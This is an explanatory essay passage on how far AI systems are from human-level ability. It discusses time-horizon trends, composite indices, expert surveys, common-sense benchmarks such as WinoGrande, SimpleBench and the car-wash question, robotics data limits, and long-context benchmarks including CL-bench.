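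Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those two years may have come from the small differences in difficulty between tasks in that range.

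Even a well-measured trend isn't enough to predict what happens next. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the later data and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts. The data also can't show where growth will level off, because a curve that levels off looks exponential at first.

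Even if the horizon keeps doubling, it is unclear when it would count as human-level, because the scale doesn't mark human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with METR's human testers, who also fail at long tasks. It draws a success curve for the testers and looks for the longest task at which a model is more reliable than they are. If people finish 40% of tasks of some length and a model finishes 50%, the model is ahead. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The new measure pointed to human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

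That comparison is fairer to the models, but it depends on why the people failed. A contractor may give up on a long task that an employee would have to finish. METR's testers also lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelancers.

The suite covers a small part of human work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also do worse on messier tasks. MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, saw the central question as how far gains on automatically checked tasks carry over to work where success is harder to measure. Results on METR's own judgement tasks suggest they carry over poorly.

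### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, covers more kinds of task by combining dozens of benchmarks. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models saturate them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. The ECI can still compare them, using a method explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025). If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help to show how hard A and C are relative to each other. Exam boards use a similar method to compare candidates who sat different papers.

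The calculation gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores from this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above, 88%. Each further 10-point gain in capability adds less to the score, so a nearly saturated benchmark makes progress look slower than it is.

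Only the gap between C and D affects the predictions, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. Stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match would also leave them unchanged. Epoch therefore had to choose a scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are not percentages, and no number on the scale represents a person's ability.

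Epoch could try to add people to its index by having them take the same tests, but one person's scores on different tests would imply different capabilities. For example, two benchmarks might be equally hard for models, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, where one asks for the number of objects in a cluttered picture and the other asks graduate-level chemistry questions. A typical adult might score 95% on the pictures, which implies a capability of 179, and 25% on the chemistry, which implies 139. A chemist's scores would imply different values. The index works reasonably well for models because those that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, but people don't find the same benchmarks hard that models do.

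The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for comparing models and checking whether progress has sped up, but it can't be used to measure what fraction of the distance to human-level ability AI has covered. It also misses any ability its benchmarks don't test. If none of them tests whether a model can learn a job over several months, models can keep scoring higher without gaining that ability.

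### Expert judgement

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes asking experienced AI experts what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5–10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At a steady rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson was right to ask about subfields, because a specialist in, say, computer vision has seen that work up close. But his sample was small and informal, and the extrapolation assumes a steady pace, which most researchers in a larger survey did not report. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) found that 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, while 10% thought it had been faster in the first. The median respondent had worked in the field for six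 years, so most had arrived during the deep learning boom.

The hills argument suggests a further problem with Hanson's question. A researcher can't say that a field has come 10% of the way without some idea of the other 90%. Researchers will overestimate the percentage if they can't see most of the remaining problems, and may underestimate it if they overlook that one method may solve several problems at once.

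Another approach is to ask whether current methods can reach human level at all. For its 2025 *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could expect scaling to fail and still expect a new method within five years, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that AGI is far away, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The meaning of "current approaches" also shifts as developers change how they train models and what software they put around them.

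Some surveys measure the distance to human level by asking researchers for dates, but the answers can be hard to interpret. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when asked the same about every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate of the distance and were reacting to the wording.

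### "80%" of the way to AGI

In September 2026, news coverage of GPT-6 Astra included an estimate that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. The figure comes from *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME feature published on August 26, before the launch. *OpenAI押注Astra*, a summary of the TIME interviews by the Chinese journalist 董, credits the figure to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. It was one executive's estimate, not a test result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that the company was not quite there but would have, by the end of the year, an internal system that he would call AGI.

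*OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an analysis from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, argues that nobody outside OpenAI can check what the 80% is a percentage of. The figure could be read in several ways, with very different implications.

If Chen's 80% meant the share of economically valuable tasks on which AI outperforms people, OpenAI would already have reached AGI, because its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most" such work. That would contradict Altman.

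If Chen meant that 80% of the time had passed, counting from OpenAI's founding 10.7 years before the article appeared, the remaining 20% would take another 2.7 years and end in the spring of 2029. Altman's date was only four months after the article. For those four months to be the last 20%, the count would have to start in the spring of 2025.

Estimates of the remaining distance also depend on whether progress is measured by task length or by the number of times that length has doubled. If AGI meant a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and progress started at one minute, the whole distance would be about 17 doublings. After 80% of those doublings, a model could do tasks of about 190 hours, just under 10% of the target length. Yet at one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the target in about another year.

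Perhaps the most likely reading is that Chen meant the share of known research problems that OpenAI had solved. This reading is also the most vulnerable to the hills argument. If the company had completed 80 of 100 known units of work, and the last 20 expose another 60, it was only halfway when Chen spoke.

None of this shows that Chen was wrong. People who run a research programme know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in appearing close to AGI. 钛媒体 proposes a reasonable test, which is whether OpenAI can point to an internal system by the end of 2026 that clearly outperforms people on a broad set of economically valuable tasks chosen by someone independent. The site argues that if OpenAI can't, the 80% figure was marketing.

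### Different distances for the same models

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ability profile score roughly doubled, from 27 to 57, and the 50% horizon on METR's January suite grew about 60-fold. The profile counts how many human abilities a model has, up to a ceiling in each, while the horizon tracks one group of skills with no ceiling. A model that improved enormously at programming but still could not form a lasting memory would produce this pair of results.

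Scores for the models of autumn 2026 disagree more widely, sometimes on a single test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. As 钛媒体 notes, the ARC Prize Foundation's breakdown shows that the model scored 62.7% in a neutral setup and 99.9% only with OpenAI's own software. The 37-point difference measures how much the surrounding software helped.

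Data from inside AI companies show shorter time horizons than METR's task suite does. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, while METR's November estimate gave recent models about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters estimated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

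Some of that gap may come from the conversion, because the forecasters inferred those horizons from the past relationship between the index and METR's results, which may not hold for newer models. An error in the human times as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would account for a factor of 2.3, far less than 33. The tasks themselves must explain much of the difference, since a company's research depends on unwritten knowledge and unclear goals that METR's designers deliberately kept out of most of their tasks.

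Naam also found that the gap was growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success lengthened much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The doubling time had held up better under statistical checks than any other figure in METR's data, but those checks could only show that it was right for METR's tasks.

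## Common sense in language and in the physical world

METR's designers kept unwritten knowledge out of most of their tasks, but ordinary conversation depends on it. Someone who says "I dropped a glass, so mind your feet" doesn't add that glass breaks or that the pieces are sharp. Common sense is this everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes, which speakers leave unsaid because they expect everyone to have it. A newcomer to a workplace already has common sense, but not the unstated facts particular to that workplace.

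Language models learn mainly from text, which seldom states common-sense knowledge. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed that writers mention murder more often than breathing, a problem they called reporting bias. A program that estimated how often things happen from word counts would rank murder as more common than breathing.

Text can imply a fact that nobody states. Few people write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but in most accounts of a car wash somebody drives in. A model could learn the fact from thousands of such accounts. Reporting bias is therefore a reason to expect gaps in a model's common sense, but only tests can show whether they exist.

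### From Winograd schemas to WinoGrande

The best-known test of common sense in language uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", people know from experience that "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a challenge built on such pairs. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language contained the first such pair.

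The test gives a program one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences and is right half the time. To beat 50%, a program has to connect "large" with the trophy and "small" with the suitcase. Levesque expected this to require knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

Programs beat the Winograd Schema Challenge in less than a decade. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that no program did much better than guessing at a public contest in 2016. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the second team used a version of the language model RoBERTa that had been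 fine-tuned, or given extra training on a particular kind of problem.

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the challenge, but they joined Kocijan in concluding that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. One reason was that the test itself was hard to check. Levesque had ruled out sentences that a program could solve by matching words that often occur together. In one such sentence, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast, and a program could match "racecar" with "fast" without knowing anything about overtaking. But whether two words often occur together depends on which texts one counts. Good schemas were also hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences.

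The other reason was that a narrow test attracts narrow solutions. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence without making progress on understanding language. Kocijan and colleagues say that Hofstadter and the other early critics were right. Their conclusion is about the test, though, and a 90% score doesn't prove that a model either has or lacks common sense.

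Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, the team that reached 90.1%, also built *WinoGrande* (2020), a larger test filtered to remove problems that could be solved through word associations. They collected about 44,000 problems from online workers and used RoBERTa to turn each one into a list of numbers that reflected its wording. Then they trained many very simple programs on random samples of these lists and tested them on the remaining problems. The programs were too simple for common-sense reasoning, so if most of them got a problem right, its wording had probably given the answer away. The team removed such problems and repeated the process on the rest.

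The best models scored between 59% and 79% on the filtered problems, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94%. But training on WinoGrande also raised RoBERTa's score on the older challenge to 90.1%. Such a filter removes only the associations that its simple programs can detect. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, but as with RoBERTa's result, the higher score could reflect better common sense or a better ability to spot faint associations.

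### SimpleBench

SimpleBench's questions are designed to mislead models that rely on association. They cover space and time, social situations, and trick wording, and they need no more than high-school knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times.

| Model | Released | Score |
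|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | – | 83.7% |

With six options, guessing gives about 17%, so GPT-4o did no better than chance. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, below chance, which suggests that it was choosing the misleading options. Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter on benchmark leaders that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, when it was still just short of the human baseline. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company, gives the leaderboard as of September 8. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, at 86.5%, had passed the baseline, and the standard GPT-6 Astra was a tenth of a point below it. The SimpleBench team has since struck out the statement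 on its website that people still surpassed the best models.

The human baseline is too imprecise to show that the models are ahead. Nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the uncertainty would be about five points either way, and the leading models are only three points above the baseline. A safer conclusion is that the best models matched a few ordinary adults about two years after GPT-4o scored at about chance level.

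### The car-wash question

A similar example reached a much larger audience in February 2026, when a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models, then put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 said to walk. When Opper asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. The usual reason given for walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance. Two of the models that said to drive when first asked gave the odd reason that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes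 more than the drive does.

Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question, and only 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. The two figures measure different things, because each person answered once and most who were right would presumably be right again, while GPT-5 changed its answer from one attempt to the next. Still, more than a quarter of the people made the mistake, so one such error is poor evidence that a model lacks common sense.

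Models released a few months later did little better. In Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models chose walking, including GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. The Chinese model GLM-5, which had been right eight times out of ten in the first test, now recommended walking to spare the engine. Newer models have since been released, so the poll only describes the first half of 2026. The question is also less useful for testing them, because developers know about it and models now train on text that discusses it.

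### Missing knowledge or a familiar puzzle

A model that answers "walk" may lack the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Or it may have that knowledge but treat the question as a familiar puzzle about short distances, where the answer is usually to walk. Developers have to supply the knowledge in the first case, perhaps from sources other than text, and change how models use it in the second.

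Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered correctly without instructions. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%, although they contained no facts about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

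The improvement is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions, used alone with the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the right answer in all 100 attempts. When the instructions were placed inside two long prompts of the kind companies use in products, they produced it in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. In four of those six correct answers, the model said to drive without mentioning that the car had to be there. In five other attempts, it mentioned the requirement but still failed to recommend driving.

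*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water or filling an electric car at a petrol pump. Each request included figures that made it look like a calculation exercise. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to work out a plan 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The models did worse on requests that contained more irrelevant numbers.

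The models often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact in these cases without the surrounding task, the models could usually supply it. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but the task suppressed it. That is convincing for the cases they examined, but in those cases the model had already shown that it knew something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 also carried out 31% of the requests without objecting, and some of those failures could still come from missing knowledge. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team kept only requests that a strong model had failed.

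The most informative experiment varied the distance. Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read and asked about distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards walking:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive s means that the model favours walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, s should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance, because the car has to be there however close the place is. But in all seven models, s fell with distance in both cases, and the two curves had nearly the same shape:

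s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving. The models responded to the need for the car, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge. But they gave that need a fixed weight against the distance, when the need alone should have decided the answer. Six of the seven therefore recommended walking when the car wash was near and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

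The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it had only a weak preference for walking, with s at 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to bring s down to −1.6 for the car wash. Its answers alone would have suggested that it understood the question.

This is why Li and colleagues also tested models on 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. One pair swaps a couch, which is too heavy to carry, for a lamp. Selectivity is how often a model picks the option the requirement calls for before the edit, minus how often it picks that option after the edit. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores zero.

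| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it sometimes acted on one that didn't exist. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, though the raters' score is somewhat inflated because the team kept only the pairs on which the raters largely agreed. The results on these pairs also cast doubt on whether better prompts would help. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a separate set of questions but did not make it more selective, so the prompt may only have made the model more cautious. Jo's instructions could have had the same effect, which Jo can't rule out after measuring only how often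 the model said to drive.

These experiments suggest that most car-wash failures come from habit rather than ignorance. That is somewhat encouraging for developers, because a habit should be easier to change than a gap in knowledge is to fill, and SimpleBench scores have risen fast. But a person with common sense applies it without being prompted. A model that has the information that a car must be at the car wash, but still recommends walking, has not met the adult threshold on that question.

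### Elementary tasks in November 2026

The best models now pass most elementary tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on November 24, 2026, is a set of 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on that stricter measure, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

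The exam has only 16 questions on common sense and physical reasoning, so it is more useful for showing where models fail at other simple tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In one question, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. They chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The concentration of errors in vision is still a bad sign for robots, which need to see objects to handle them.

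### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could hardly acquire "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people perform them without effort and underrate them. Abstract reasoning is recent, so human brains have had little time to adapt to it and people find it hard.

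The paradox has held up well as a description. A model can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that robots struggle to tidy a kitchen. It is weaker as a law, partly because people remember the striking cases and overlook tasks that people and computers both do well, such as recognizing a friend's face, or both do badly, such as predicting the stock market.

Face recognition is also a problem for the evolutionary explanation. Primates have been telling faces apart for millions of years, yet computers learned to do it well within a few years of getting enough labelled photographs. This suggests that how hard a skill is for computers depends at least as much on the supply of training data as on the skill's evolutionary age. If so, robots should improve as their data grow, and the paradox is temporary.

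Robots have very little data to learn from. People have filled the internet with text and pictures, but nobody had a reason to record the forces and joint movements involved in folding a towel. Researchers usually collect this data by having a person steer a robot by remote control, which produces at most one hour of data for each hour of work. For DROID, a shared dataset published in 2024, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year gathering 350 hours. Data from one robot may also transfer poorly to another with different arms or cameras.

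Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That November the company Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of robot data, an exceptionally large collection.

### What household robots can do

Impressive videos of household robots often don't show that a person is controlling the robot. In October 2025, the company 1X demonstrated Neo, a humanoid robot it was about to sell for home use, to Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*. An employee in a virtual reality headset controlled Neo throughout the demonstration, and the robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

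Published success rates for robots working on their own were modest at the start of 2026. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on each of a series of awkward chores, such as turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts on average.

Longer chores are harder still. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, organized at Stanford University, has 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, where a robot has to move around a home and use both hands. The winning entry in 2025, by Ilia Larchenko, Gleb Zarin and Akash Karnatak, earned 26% of the available credit and completed about 12% of its attempts. There is no human baseline in the simulation, but most adults would expect to manage nearly all of these chores at home.

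Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that robots struggle in unstructured environments, and named self-driving vehicles as the exception. Cars have been easier to automate because developers had data from millions of miles of driving and because a driver mainly has to avoid touching things. A household robot has to touch almost everything it works on, including objects that bend, spill or break.

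### Learning how the world works from video

Yann LeCun saw getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it as the first obstacle, and he thinks larger language models won't overcome it. In 2024 he compared the amount of data in a model's training text with the amount a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That adds up to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time.

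Bytes are a crude measure, because most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful, since a learner can discover regularities only where things repeat. The comparison also can't show that vision is necessary, because people born blind acquire common sense, presumably from touch, hearing and conversation.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. If it is trained to predict the next frames of a video, it spends effort on details that no system can predict and that are of little use, such as the position of every leaf on a windy day. LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that the system compress each part of a video into a summary and predict only the summary of what comes next. The summaries can leave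 out the leaves and keep useful details, such as a car that is about to pull out.

In June 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested this idea on robot arms with a model called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings, so that it could link movements to their effects. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicted the results of many possible movements and carried out the one whose predicted result was closest to the picture. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65–80% of attempts.

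This is good evidence that a robot can learn useful physics from video that contains no robot commands. It is still far from housework, because the arms worked at a table and people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop world models further.

Researchers who scale existing methods reply that language models already contain much of the knowledge a robot needs. For RT-2, in 2023, Google DeepMind took a model trained on pictures and text from the web and trained it further to output robot movements as text. On tasks and objects missing from its robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. Physical Intelligence also starts from a model trained on web pictures and text. Generalist reports that its robots improve predictably with more data and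 larger models.

Both camps rely on enormous amounts of data, so they disagree mainly about whether a system that starts from language and adds robot data can learn to anticipate physical events well enough, or whether it needs a separate model trained to predict them. Published results don't yet settle this, because researchers have mostly tested the two approaches on different tasks under different conditions. A fair comparison would test both on the same robot, with the same hours of robot data, in the same unfamiliar homes.

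## Understanding context

Common sense is much the same everywhere, but most jobs also depend on facts about a particular company, client or project. These facts are part of a task's context. "Understanding context" can mean finding and combining facts in a long input, learning a new rule from the input, or filling in information that nobody wrote down. A model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another, so *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that uses documents, charts and pictures, scores finding evidence separately from applying new information and learning new knowledge.

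Suppose the sales manager of a furniture company writes, "Please draw up the chair quote for Dalton School." The manager sends the same request to a new employee, a colleague who has worked there for 15 years, and a model with access to the company's files. To get the quote right, each has to work out from old emails how many chairs the school needs, apply a discount policy the company issued this morning, and allow for a few things that only long-serving staff know.

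### Finding and combining facts in a long input

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2020, GPT-3's window held about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, from August 2026, has a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Windows are still finite, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) points out that new material often pushes out what came before.

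Inside the window, the model relies on a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine information. Since the total is fixed, irrelevant text competes with relevant text. If one relevant token outscores each of n irrelevant ones by s, its share of the weight is:

weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

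With s at 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 2% among a million. Real models run many attention steps and can learn to make s larger, so the token's weight doesn't have to shrink this much. But a developer who lengthens the context window also has to train the model to use it.

Early tests of long inputs hid one sentence in unrelated text and asked about it. This is fairly easy because the sentence is out of place and usually shares words with the question. Preparing a quote for a school's chairs is harder when the facts are spread across several documents. One email says that the school's exam hall will seat 180, a delivery note lists 120 chairs, and a third message mentions that the school sent ten back. The school needs 70 more chairs, but no document contains that number, and the message about returns looks irrelevant until the reader thinks of subtracting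 them. The chance of missing at least one fact also grows with the number of facts needed. A model that finds each fact 98% of the time, independently of the others, will find all of ten facts 82% of the time and all of 50 facts only 36% of the time.

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo got about 76% of the questions right when the document came first and about 54% when it was in the middle, slightly below the 56% it got with no documents at all.

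In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested whether models could find a sentence planted in a long text without relying on words it shared with the question. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. All the models were advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, most scored less than half as well as they had on short texts, and GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

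Scores have since risen quickly. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. Two of the models tested, the finished version of Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, came out that month. On very long inputs, Hy4 scored 88.9 out of 100, up 41 points from its preview version, and Qwen4-Max scored 77.8, up 33 points from its predecessor.

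Models have outscored people working under a time limit on at least one test. LongBench v2 consists of difficult multiple-choice questions about long documents. When it appeared in 2024, human experts with 15 minutes per question got 54% right. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports scores of 58% to 63% for three Chinese open models. The experts would surely have done better with a day to read, though an employer may care more about what people can do in 15 minutes.

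Even this ability varies from test to test. One of the three, a preview of Tencent's Hy3, beat the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B by four points on LongBench v2. But it scored 33% against Qwen's 70% on a version of MRCR, which asks a model to pick out one of several nearly identical passages in a long conversation. By Tencent's own figures, quoted in 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), the model's MRCR score rose from 42.9% in the April preview to 75.1% in the finished version in July.

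A current model would probably beat the new employee at this stage of the chair quote, since it can read years of email in minutes. The long-serving colleague may simply remember that ten chairs came back.

### Learning a new rule from the input

A discount policy issued this morning gives 10% off orders of 50 chairs or more, but only 5% to customers who have returned goods in the past year. The policy is easy to find but harder to apply to Dalton School, which is ordering 70 chairs and has returned ten. Experience can make mistakes more likely, since a long-serving colleague may apply the old policy out of habit, and a model may use the kind of discount most common in its training text.

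When context windows held only a few pages, developers couldn't give a model a whole manual, so they had little chance to find out whether it could learn from one. This is masking, since developers could see the problem only after they lengthened the windows.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from Tencent and Fudan University, built *CL-bench* to test this ability. Specialists wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or the records of an experiment, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The specialists invented some of the material, altered real facts for some, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Each context took about 20 hours of expert work. The input contains everything a model needs, so it doesn't have to search.

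Each task comes with a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average. Another model, GPT-5.1, checks the answer against the list, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. People reviewed 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts and found more than 90% of them accurate.

In one task, the context is the documentation for a fictional drone delivery service. A user wants drone D-998 to fly hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model should refuse and write a safe sequence using only documented commands, including a compulsory airspace request. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its alternative sequence left out the airspace request, although it mentioned a related error code in its explanation. It also never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

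Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts, so models were learning something from the input. The models did worst on tasks that required working out a rule from data or acting within a simulated environment, solving about 11%. Most were much better at looking up and applying regulations than at giving legal advice, which also requires deciding which facts matter.

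Later models have improved only a little:

| Model | Scores reported | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 23.7% | – |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | 23.8% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 24.8% | – |
| Kimi K3 | September 2026 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Hy4 Preview | September 2026 | 27.6% | 21.5% |

The gain of about four points is not much larger than the difference between two measurements of the same model. *From Context to Skills* (2026) measured GPT-5.1 at 21.1%, and Dou and colleagues got 21.2% when they set it to reason less. The September comparison also left out all the leading American models, and the top-scoring model comes from the company that helped create the test.

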